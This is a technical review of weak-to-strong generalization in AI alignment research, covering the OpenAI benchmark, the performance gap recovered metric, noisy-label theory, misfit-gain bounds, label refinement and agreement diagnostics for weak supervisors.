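# Noisy-label learning and debiasing methods on weak-to-strong generalization benchmarks

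## The weak-to-strong benchmark and what ordinary fine-tuning recovers

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable model to outperform a less capable one whose predictions served as its training labels. The less capable model is the weak supervisor, its predictions are the weak labels, and the more capable model is the strong student. Many weak labels are wrong. Noisy-label learning, an older branch of machine learning, has many methods for training on data with wrong labels, and researchers have tried many of them on weak-to-strong tasks. Whether such a method helps depends on how well the student performs without it and on the kind of errors the supervisor makes.

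Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the benchmark in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a problem in AI alignment. Developers steer current language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad, but nobody could reliably check a million lines of intricate code from a superhuman model. Nobody can yet run the experiment with such a model, so the benchmark substitutes a small model for the human and a large model for the superhuman one.

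They thought the student might simply reproduce the supervisor's judgments, including the mistakes, since the training objective rewards this. Alternatively, the flawed labels might be enough to indicate which task the student should perform, and the student would perform it using the representations it acquired in pretraining. The supervisor would then only have to elicit an ability the student already had.

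### The procedure

The benchmark needs a dataset with known correct answers (the clean labels) and two pretrained models of different size. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related items, such as several answers to one question, in the same half. They fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on the clean labels of the first half. They then used its predictions on the second half as weak labels. If the supervisor had labelled its own training data, it would have looked better than it is because it would have partly memorized the answers. They trained the large model, the student, on the second half with the weak labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on clean labels. Its test performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do under perfect supervision.

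In naive fine-tuning, the baseline for everything that follows, the student minimises ordinary cross-entropy against the weak labels. In a two-class task, if $f_w(x)$ is the probability that the supervisor assigns to class 1 on input $x$ and $f(x)$ is the student's probability, the loss on that input is

$$-\,f_w(x)\log f(x)\;-\;(1-f_w(x))\log(1-f(x)).$$

The fine-tuning loss is smallest when $f(x)=f_w(x)$, so a student that minimised it perfectly on unlimited data would copy its supervisor. Any improvement over the supervisor therefore comes from the student not fitting the labels completely.

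Burns and colleagues ran the procedure in three settings, with base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. The weak labels are soft (class probabilities) in two of the settings and hard (a single answer) in the third.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | one of two classes | best first move | which of two chatbot replies a person preferred |
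| Data | 22 public datasets, each split in half | 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, 50,000 others for the student | proprietary ChatGPT comparisons, split in half |
| Weak labels | soft | hard | soft |
| Training | 2 epochs, with early stopping | 5 epochs | 1 epoch |

The language datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, natural language inference and sentiment, among other things. Burns and colleagues turned each one into a balanced two-class problem, so guessing scores 50%. For early stopping, they measured agreement with the weak labels in a validation set, which a real user without clean labels could also do. They checked their methods against the ground truth many times during development, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks from these checks.

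### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that scores below its supervisor has a negative PGR.

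PGR is a ratio, so it can rank students differently than accuracy does, as it did in a small image-classification experiment by Burns and colleagues. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on the ImageNet test images. The students were linear classifiers on top of two frozen DINO models, which had learned from images without class labels. The student built on the smaller DINO model reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The second student is 3.5 points more accurate but has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

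PGR also becomes more sensitive to small changes in student accuracy when the supervisor and ceiling are close together. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), in which Qwen-1.8B supervises Qwen-14B, includes a comparison where the supervisor's accuracy is 83.8% and the ceiling is 93.4%. There, one percentage point of student accuracy changes PGR by about 0.10, twice as much as in the example with 60% and 80%.

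### What naive fine-tuning recovered in 2023

Burns and colleagues found positive PGR in almost every setting they tested. On the language tasks, naive fine-tuning recovered a median of more than 20% of the gap across datasets, even with very weak supervisors and students with many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

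The paper reports two figures for recovery at the widest gaps between supervisor and student. Its summary puts typical recovery at about half when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, but its detailed results put the median at about 25% for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student. The 25% figure is the baseline against which Burns and colleagues measured the improvement from their auxiliary confidence loss, an added loss term that rewards the student for agreeing with its own hardened prediction.

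On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% with supervisors not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on the language tasks. Some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same pretrained model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data included chess games, so the model was a strong baseline even before fine-tuning, and a positive PGR on chess does not guarantee that the weak labels improved the student.

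Naive fine-tuning did worst on reward modeling, where it usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. This setting is the closest to alignment practice, because a reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and RLHF trains the chatbot against those predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded in 2023 that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. In the conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) replaced "will likely" with "may", which seems safer because the experiment had no human supervisors.

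Students much stronger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass through the data, as they began to fit the supervisor's errors. When Burns and colleagues stopped training at the step with the best ground-truth accuracy, PGR on the language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than when they stopped according to the weak labels. On reward modeling, the gain was around 5 points. Stopping this way is cheating, because it uses clean labels the student isn't supposed to have, but it shows that imitating errors hurt the student's performance. A method that reduced this imitation without clean labels could recover some of that loss.

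Burns and colleagues point out two features of the setup that may make all these figures too optimistic as a guide to superhuman models. The first is that the pretraining text probably contained material much like the language tasks, written by people who knew the answers, which could make the ability unusually easy to elicit. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because the DINO models had never seen class labels, and its students still recovered about half the gap. The second, which no experiment with today's students settles, is that a future model trained on a great deal of human text may be very good at predicting human mistakes, while GPT-4 had no special practice at predicting a smaller model's mistakes.

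### Models in later studies

Few researchers outside OpenAI could repeat the work with GPT-4 base models, and later studies have mostly used open models. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, an early replication, used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets that could show a difference. Four others could not, because every model was already near perfect on them. The replication computed PGR from ROC AUC (the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one), whereas Burns and colleagues used accuracy. Its default loss also included the confidence term, so its main result is not strictly for naive fine-tuning.

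The gaps between weak and strong models are even narrower in other studies. *EnsemW2S* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B on labels from Qwen2.5-3B models. *Trust Functions* (2026) covers OLMo2 students from 1 to 13 billion parameters and Qwen3 students from 0.6 to 14 billion. Results on pairs like these are only indirect evidence about the largest gaps tested in 2023, where naive fine-tuning left the most performance unrecovered.

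In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a harder version of the benchmark at Anthropic. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervises Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences and on checking solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Most of their baselines, including training on the weak labels, reached a PGR of around 0.2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data and reached at most 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same data. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

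### Three kinds of label noise

Weak labels appear to be noisy labels. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) survey 62 training methods and classify label noise by what the probability of an error depends on.

Under uniform noise, every label has the same probability $\tau$ of being wrong, and with $c$ classes, each wrong class has probability $\tau/(c-1)$. For example, if a faulty script corrupts 40% of the labels in a ten-class image collection this way, a picture of a dog has about a 4.4% chance of being labeled "ship" and the same chance of being labeled "cat".

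Under class-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the true class. The noise transition matrix $T_{ij}=p(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)$ gives the probability that an example of class $i$ receives label $j$. For example, annotators confuse dogs with cats more often than with fish, so the dog-to-cat entry is larger than the dog-to-fish entry. In a two-class task, two error rates, one for each class, determine the whole matrix.

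With instance-dependent noise, the probability also depends on the individual input and becomes $\rho_{ij}(x)=p(\tilde y=j\mid y=i,x)$. An annotator may label dogs correctly in daylight photographs but mistake them for cats in dark ones. Similarly, a small language model might judge the sentiment of plain sentences well but misread ironic ones. *Deep Learning with Label Noise* (2022) treats this kind of noise as the most realistic, because some examples are harder to label than others of the same class.

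Noisy-label methods looked like a natural remedy. Large neural networks can fit a training set with any proportion of corrupted labels and then do badly on new data, and Song and colleagues found that common regularisation techniques still leave a significant loss of accuracy. They put the share of corrupted labels in real datasets at between 8.0% and 38.5%. The supervisor in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* falls within that range, since it is 83.8% accurate and so gets about 16% of its answers wrong. *Co-teaching* (2018), which trains two networks that screen examples for each other, had already reported robust training under extremely noisy labels.

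That record came from simulated noise, though. Song and colleagues observe that most existing algorithms deal with instance-independent noise, because instance-dependent noise is complicated to model. Theoretical work was also limited. According to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), earlier work on noise-robust losses covered only uniform and class-dependent noise, and guarantees for instance-dependent noise came with restrictions such as linear classifiers.

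A small model errs where its capacity runs out, so its errors depend on the input. Burns and colleagues judged such errors "much harder to address than uniform label noise". They also described the task as a debiasing problem, but most debiasing methods start from a known bias, such as a group of people on whom the model does badly, and here the student has no description of its supervisor's errors. If those errors are systematic and follow a pattern that the student can learn, more data will teach the student the pattern more thoroughly.

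### Where a method can intervene

Methods for improving on naive fine-tuning can change the loss so that a label that disagrees with the student's own prediction has less effect on its parameters. They can also correct labels before or during training, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does for part of its data. Other methods select which examples the student sees. *Trust Functions* estimates from the supervisor's internal representations whether each weak label is right, and keeps the labels that score highest. Reweighting keeps every example but gives the doubtful ones less weight. All of these have counterparts in the survey by Song and colleagues, whose groups include robust losses, loss adjustment (by label correction or reweighting) and sample selection. Intervening on the supervisors has no counterpart there, presumably because annotators in ordinary noisy-label work have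 finished before training begins. In the weak-to-strong setting, the experimenter also trains the supervisor, and can combine several supervisors into an ensemble, as in *EnsemW2S*, or place models of intermediate size between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues found that intermediate models improved PGR on chess but helped little on the language tasks and not at all for reward modeling.

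## Why random label errors cancel out and systematic ones do not

Random label errors make a training set less informative, but under certain conditions they don't change which classifier is best. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) derives these conditions for binary classification, and a weak supervisor's systematic errors violate them.

### When the best classifier stays the same

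A loss $L(f(x),y)$ measures how badly a classifier $f$ predicts the label $y$ on input $x$. Its average over all inputs with their true labels is the clean risk $R(f)$. Suppose uniform noise flips labels at a rate $h$, and write $\bar y$ for the wrong label. The average loss against these labels is the noisy risk:

$$R_h(f)=E\big[(1-h)\,L(f(x),y)+h\,L(f(x),\bar y)\big].$$

Ghosh and colleagues consider symmetric losses, whose values for the two labels add up to a constant $C$ for every input and every classifier. For such a loss, $L(f(x),\bar y)$ equals $C-L(f(x),y)$, and substituting this gives

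$$R_h(f)=(1-2h)\,R(f)+hC.$$

The term $hC$ is the same for every classifier. If $h$ is below one half, $1-2h$ is positive, so the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. At exactly one half, all classifiers have the same noisy risk and the labels are useless. Above one half, the ranking reverses.

The simplest symmetric loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $C=1$ and the risk is the error rate. If $h$ is 0.3, a classifier with 10% clean error disagrees with 34% of the noisy labels, and one with 20% clean error disagrees with 38%. The better classifier still has the lower error on the noisy labels, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, so it takes more examples to detect.

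Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because $-\log f(x)-\log(1-f(x))$ grows without limit as $f(x)$ approaches 0 or 1. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) found that the 0-1 loss tolerates noise well, squared error tolerates only uniform noise, and the other losses it examined are not noise-tolerant. Even so, cross-entropy can give the right answers under uniform noise if the student is flexible enough. According to *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021), a loss of this type recovers the probabilities of the noisy labels instead of the true ones. If the true answer is certain and $h$ is 0.2, the student gives the right class a probability of 0.8 instead of 1, so its answer is still right. Problems arise when the student is too simple to match the noisy probabilities, or when a large network memorizes individual labels from a finite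 training set.

With more than two classes, a symmetric loss tolerates even more uniform noise. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) cites a limit of $(k-1)/k$ for $k$ classes. In a ten-class task, nearly 90% of the labels can be wrong, because the right label is still more common than any single wrong one.

### When the error rate depends on the input

If the probability of a wrong label varies with the input, the same substitution gives

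$$R_h(f)=E\big[(1-2h(x))\,L(f(x),y)\big]+C\,E[h(x)].$$

Each input now has its own weight, $1-2h(x)$. If $h(x)$ is below one half everywhere, all the weights are positive, but they are unequal. A classifier that has to make some errors can lower its noisy risk by making them where the labels are noisiest, even if it then makes more errors overall. Ghosh and colleagues therefore add the condition that some available classifier has zero clean risk, since such a classifier is best under any positive weights. If the lowest achievable clean risk is instead $\varepsilon$, training on the noisy labels gives a clean risk of at most $\varepsilon/(1-2h_{\max})$, where $h_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate. If $h_{\max}$ is 40%, this bound is $5\varepsilon$.

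Class-dependent noise is easier to correct than input-dependent noise because the correction requires only two flip rates, whereas input-dependent noise would require the flip rate at every input. When the flip rates $h_1$ for class 1 and $h_2$ for class 2 add up to less than 1, Ghosh and colleagues multiply the loss on every example labeled as class 2 by $(1-h_1+h_2)/(1-h_2+h_1)$, which makes the weights of the two classes equal again.

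A weak supervisor is an extreme case of input-dependent noise. A model with fixed parameters gives the same hard label every time it sees a question, so $h(x)$ is 0 where the supervisor is right and 1 where it is wrong. The weights become $+1$ and $-1$, and on inputs with weight $-1$, a student lowers its noisy risk by giving the wrong answer. Under the 0-1 loss, the noisy risk is the share of inputs on which student and supervisor disagree, so a student that copies the supervisor, including its errors, has zero noisy risk. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the condition for noise tolerance applies to each input separately.

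Students nevertheless outperform their supervisors because they generalize across similar inputs, whose labels jointly determine the student's answer. Whether that answer is correct depends on the average flip rate over the inputs the student treats alike.

### Ten clusters of questions

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions in ten clusters of 100, and all the questions in a cluster have the same right answer. The supervisor labels 200 questions wrongly, so its accuracy is 80%. The student answers every question in a cluster with the cluster's most common label. Its accuracy therefore depends only on how the 200 errors are distributed among the clusters.

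| Where the 200 wrong labels are | Clusters with a wrong majority | Student accuracy | PGR (ceiling 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every cluster | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 in each of two clusters | 2 | 80% | 0 |
| 60 in each of three clusters, 20 across the other seven | 3 | 70% | −0.5 |

The student answers every question correctly when the errors are spread evenly, because each cluster still has 80 correct labels. If the errors are concentrated in two clusters, it learns a wrong answer for each. In the last row, most labels in three clusters are wrong, and the student applies the majority answer to every question in those clusters. It does worse than its supervisor because it gets wrong the 40 questions in each that the supervisor had labeled correctly.

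Independent random errors would look much like the first row. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a cluster contains 20 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A wrong majority would be more than seven standard deviations above that average, and even less likely in a larger cluster. But adding questions to the two mislabeled clusters would only add more wrong labels.

Whether errors are systematic also depends partly on the student. Suppose the 20 errors in each cluster all fall on questions that contain a double negative. For a student that ignores double negatives, the errors are scattered through the cluster and the correct labels outweigh them, but a student that detects double negatives can learn a separate, wrong answer for those questions. A more capable student may therefore learn a pattern from errors that are effectively random for a less capable one.

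### What weak labels alone cannot settle

Suppose the supervisor answers "yes" to every question in cluster 9. The right answer to all of them may be "yes", or it may be "no", in which case the supervisor is wrong on the whole cluster. The questions and weak labels are the same either way, so any training method that uses only these produces the same student and is wrong in one of the two cases. This is an identification problem, because the data don't determine the right answer however many questions the supervisor labels. The supervisor's confidence doesn't determine it either, unless there is reason to believe the supervisor is less confident when it is wrong.

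Extra information has to come from elsewhere, and one source is what the student learned in pretraining. If the student already tends to answer "no" on cluster 9 but agrees with the supervisor on the other clusters, the conflict suggests that the supervisor is wrong on cluster 9. However, the same conflict would arise if the supervisor were right and the student had learned something false in pretraining, so a method that favors the student's answer assumes that the student is more reliable than the supervisor.

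The student may also be unable to fit the errors. Its representation may allow a simple rule that is right in all ten clusters, but no simple rule that is right in eight and wrong in the other two. Training then leads the student to the first rule, which fits most of the labels, and the student does not learn the errors.

Clean labels expose a systematic error directly if they cover the region where it occurs. In the example, one correctly labeled question from cluster 9 is enough, but twenty questions drawn at random from the whole set would miss that cluster about 12% of the time.

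Additional supervisors help if they make different errors. If three supervisors each fail on two clusters, and no two fail on the same cluster, their majority vote is correct everywhere. If all three fail on cluster 9, for example because they learned from the same flawed data, their agreement is misleading. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) suggests combining weak models so that the student's gain might approach the sum of its gains from rejecting each model's errors, but leaves this for future work.

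### Why a poor fit to the weak labels can be a gain

Their main result is an inequality that shows when the inability to fit errors helps. The student's pretrained representation stays fixed, and training only chooses a function on top of it, such as a final linear layer. Labels are real numbers, and the loss is the squared difference. Let $d(a,b)=E[(a(x)-b(x))^2]$ be the average squared difference between two functions. Write $g$ for the truth, $f_w$ for the supervisor and $\hat f$ for the student that fits the weak labels as closely as it can. Then

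$$d(\hat f,g)\;\le\;d(f_w,g)-d(\hat f,f_w).$$

The last term is the misfit, the error that remains when the student has fitted the weak labels as well as possible. The inequality means that the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The result rests on two assumptions. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. It must also contain the truth. The proof starts from the expansion

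$$d(f_w,g)=d(\hat f,g)+d(\hat f,f_w)+2E\big[(g-\hat f)(\hat f-f_w)\big],$$

in which each function is evaluated at $x$. If the last term were negative, a small step from $\hat f$ towards $g$ would bring the student closer to the supervisor. Convexity guarantees that the student could take this step. But $\hat f$ is already as close to the supervisor as the student can get, so the term cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. Geometrically, this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem in which the angle at $\hat f$ is at least a right angle.

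To check this numerically, suppose the right answer is coded as 1 and the wrong one as 0, and the student outputs a single number per cluster. If 20 of the 100 labels in a cluster are wrong, the best fit is 0.8. The supervisor's average squared error is 0.2 and the student's is 0.04, so the gain is 0.16, which equals the misfit between the student and the labels. If all 100 labels are wrong, the student fits them perfectly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

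With 60 wrong labels, the student outputs 0.4. Its squared error is 0.36 against the supervisor's 0.6, a gain of 0.24, which again equals the misfit. The inequality guarantees this lower loss, but accuracy can still fall. If the student answers 1 only when its output exceeds one half, its accuracy on the cluster drops from the supervisor's 40% to zero.

When the student can only approximate the truth, with an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound acquires an extra term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. These corrections can matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained a chemistry model on weak labels from eight much smaller models and tested it on Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats. The exact inequality would limit each student's error to its supervisor's error minus the misfit, but all eight students exceeded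 that limit. The best student had an error of 1.07, compared with a limit of 0.90. Subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error did identify the best student, but measuring the supervisor's error requires clean labels.

Misfit can even indicate that the student does worse than its supervisor. In a synthetic experiment, Charikar and colleagues made the model with the better representation the supervisor, and the misfit matched the amount by which the student did worse. The same thing happened with the original roles when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, which left the larger network with a worse representation than the smaller one. Misfit can be measured without clean labels, but it does not solve the identification problem because its meaning depends on whether the student can represent the truth.

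### From squared loss to cross-entropy

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification. They replaced the squared difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two classes it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

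KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes $D(f_w\|f)$, the forward direction, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the student. The theorem needs the reverse direction, $D(f\|f_w)$. If $\hat f$ minimizes the average reverse KL divergence, the class is convex and the truth lies in it, then

$$E\big[\mathrm{CE}(g,\hat f)\big]\;\le\;E\big[\mathrm{CE}(g,f_w)\big]-E\big[D(\hat f\,\|\,f_w)\big],$$

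where $\mathrm{CE}(g,f)$ is the cross-entropy of the predictions $f$ against the true probabilities $g$. The weak labels must be soft, because the reverse divergence becomes infinite when the supervisor gives a class zero probability and the student doesn't.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved essentially the same inequality and tried reverse KL on language models. They connect the convexity assumption with fine-tuning only the last linear layer. But in classification, a sigmoid or softmax turns that layer's output into probabilities, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that the resulting functions do not form a convex set. For example, averaging two steep sigmoid curves that rise at different points produces a staircase, which is not a sigmoid. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted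 average of $k$ output layers, which adds an error term of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ to the inequality and requires the predicted probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the remedy with 100 output layers, using GPT-2 to supervise three larger GPT-2 models on four text datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger students had more misfit and lower test loss, as the theory would suggest. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas under the theorem it should be at most the gain plus the error term. One significant reason was that the students could not represent the ground truth, since even those trained on clean labels had a substantial test loss. When the researchers measured losses against the predictions of the best student trained on clean labels, rather than against the ground truth, misfit and gain were closer.

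These results do not guarantee that naive fine-tuning will work on the benchmark. Burns and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy and updated the whole language model, so their setup matches neither the direction of the divergence nor the convexity assumption in the theorem. A large student may also be able to reproduce its supervisor exactly, in which case the misfit at the optimum is zero, the theorem guarantees no improvement, and any gain depends on stopping early.

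### Disagreement limits the gain

A student that gives the same predictions as its supervisor cannot be better than its supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a bound that requires neither a convex class nor a representable truth. For the average KL divergence,

$$E\big[D(g\,\|\,f_w)\big]-E\big[D(g\,\|\,f)\big]\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{E\big[D(f_w\,\|\,f)\big]},$$

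where $c$ is a positive constant. The left side is the student's gain, and the quantity under the root is the disagreement that ordinary fine-tuning minimizes. The closer training comes to its objective, the less room for improvement remains. In their paper on reverse KL, Yao and colleagues show that the limit holds for both directions of the divergence, so changing the direction does not remove it.

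Disagreement makes a gain possible but does not ensure one. The same theorem allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by an equal amount. In the cluster with 60 wrong labels, the student and supervisor disagree on 40 questions, and the supervisor is right on all of them.

Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of having the student imitate its supervisor more closely. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to judge which of two replies was less harmful, using 4,000 examples each for the initial training, the weak supervision and the test. The students' accuracy fell as they made more passes through the weak labels. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, eventually became less accurate than its supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which scored 90.95%.

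### Why refining the labels may not be enough

Another approach is to let the strong model improve the weak labels before it learns from them. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) asked whether this approach is consistent, meaning that it reaches the right answer with unlimited data. This is a stricter standard than outperforming the supervisor, because a student can do that and still settle on an answer that no amount of extra data will correct.

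They assume that the strong model's output depends on a hidden concept, such as a persona in which it can reply. The untuned strong model mixes several concepts, and the ideal aligned model mixes the same ones in different proportions, so alignment requires no new ability. The weak supervisor has roughly the right proportions but expresses each concept with some bias, and the strong model has no information about this bias.

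Under these assumptions, training on the weak labels is inconsistent, because the student absorbs the supervisor's bias. Adding output from the untuned strong model doesn't help, since its mix of concepts is also wrong. Label refinement avoids much of the supervisor's bias by showing the strong model some weakly labeled examples, or a single weak label to correct, and asking for a new answer. The strong model in effect infers the concept from the weak labels and then replies in its own way. The distribution of the refined answers is

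$$q_{\mathrm{re}}(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(y\mid x,k)\,\hat q(k\mid x),$$

where $p(y\mid x,k)$ is the strong model's output under concept $k$ and $\hat q(k\mid x)$ is the probability that it infers this concept. If the target is always persona A but the strong model infers persona B from 10% of the prompts, about 10% of the refined answers will come from persona B. Collecting more prompts of the same kind will not change that share. When the strong model corrects one label at a time, the weight on a wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the weak label typical of the target concept and the one it expects under the wrong concept. Refinement therefore works well when the concepts are far apart and badly when the supervisor's bias makes the right concept look like a wrong one.

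Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that is consistent in their framework. It separates the strong model's output and the weak labels into concepts, matches similar concepts, and combines the proportions from the weak labels with the strong model's unbiased version of each concept. In a small persona experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, training on weak labels made the model's answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona, while a simplified version of the procedure did both.

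The researchers call the procedure idealized and doubt it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The consistency proof also assumes that the concepts can be recovered from the data and that the supervisor's version of each concept is closer to its proper counterpart than to any other. If a supervisor's bias is strong enough to make one concept resemble another, the procedure can match the wrong concepts, and collecting more weak labels will not reveal the mistake.

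## Finding out which kind of errors a weak supervisor makes

In the ten-cluster example, a supervisor with 80% accuracy produced students that were anywhere from 70% to 100% accurate, depending on where its errors fell. So the supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't predict the student's. Several diagnostics are more informative. They either compare the student's answers with the supervisor's or check whether the wrong labels follow a pattern. Most need clean labels, so they are easier to use on a benchmark than in a real application where nobody knows the right answers.

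### Student-supervisor agreement

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. Measuring it requires no clean labels. Any value below 100% is ambiguous, because when the student disagrees, it may be correcting the supervisor or making a new mistake.

In a two-class task, let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $p$ the agreement on questions the supervisor gets right, and $q$ the agreement on questions it gets wrong. Then

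$$\text{agreement}=ap+(1-a)q,\qquad \text{student accuracy}=ap+(1-a)(1-q).$$

With a supervisor that is 80% accurate, three very different students can all have 80% agreement:

| Agreement where the supervisor is right ($p$) | Agreement where it is wrong ($q$) | Overall agreement | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 75% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

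Agreement is more informative when the supervisor's accuracy is known, but measuring accuracy takes some clean labels. If a supervisor is right on 80% of questions and a student agrees with it on 90%, the student must be repeating the supervisor's errors on at least 10% of questions. Burns and colleagues found that with naive fine-tuning on the language tasks, chess and reward modeling, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

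Comparing agreement with the student's own accuracy is also useful. Agreement minus accuracy is $(1-a)(2q-1)$, so agreement is lower exactly when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. This happened in a handful of settings where the auxiliary confidence loss worked best.

Researchers can also compare the two models before any weak-to-strong training. Raw agreement is misleading here because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

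$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the probability that the models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its predicted probabilities, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Clean labels are needed only for $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$, because it depends on the models' accuracies.

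Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss. The more similar the supervisor and untrained student were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The remaining correlation is statistically significant, but it doesn't establish that making two models less similar would help. The researchers measured improvement from the student's own starting accuracy, so a large improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the student outperformed its supervisor.

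### Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes

The quantity $q$ measures copying directly, but calculating it requires clean labels to identify the supervisor's mistakes. It can help explain why a method works. For example, Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss lowered overall agreement mainly by lowering agreement on the supervisor's mistakes, as intended. A method that lowered agreement equally on right and wrong labels would discard useful supervision along with the errors.

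Goel and colleagues split the test questions further by whether a ceiling model, the strong model trained on clean labels, answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the weakly trained students were right 71.9% of the time, so they mostly used their ability to answer these questions. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students were still right 42.2% of the time. The students therefore learned some correct answers from the supervisor that fine-tuning on clean labels had not produced. A student that always favored its own predictions over its supervisor's labels would lose these answers.

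Burns and colleagues found that, surprisingly, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though larger students had more capacity to learn those errors and the researchers did not stop training early. The trend was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it persisted when the researchers measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. Overall agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modeling.

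In these experiments, the larger students learned less of the pattern in their supervisors' errors, which complicates the argument that a more capable student could learn a pattern in errors that look random to a less capable one. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Earlier research on knowledge distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, also found that students match their teachers surprisingly poorly even when they have enough capacity. A larger student may also start with a clearer representation of the right answer, which makes it harder to move towards a wrong one.

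### Agreement over training

Both kinds of agreement are more informative when tracked throughout training than when measured only at the end. A student may learn the task first and its supervisor's errors later, so measuring only the final checkpoint can miss an earlier period when the student performed much better. Overall agreement rises in both phases, so telling them apart requires measuring agreement on the supervisor's mistakes or accuracy against clean labels.

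Burns and colleagues saw accuracy decline within a single pass through the data when students were much stronger than their supervisors. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes training examples after seeing them repeatedly. These students had seen each example at most once, so they were learning patterns that carried over to new questions. When student and supervisor were closer in strength, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

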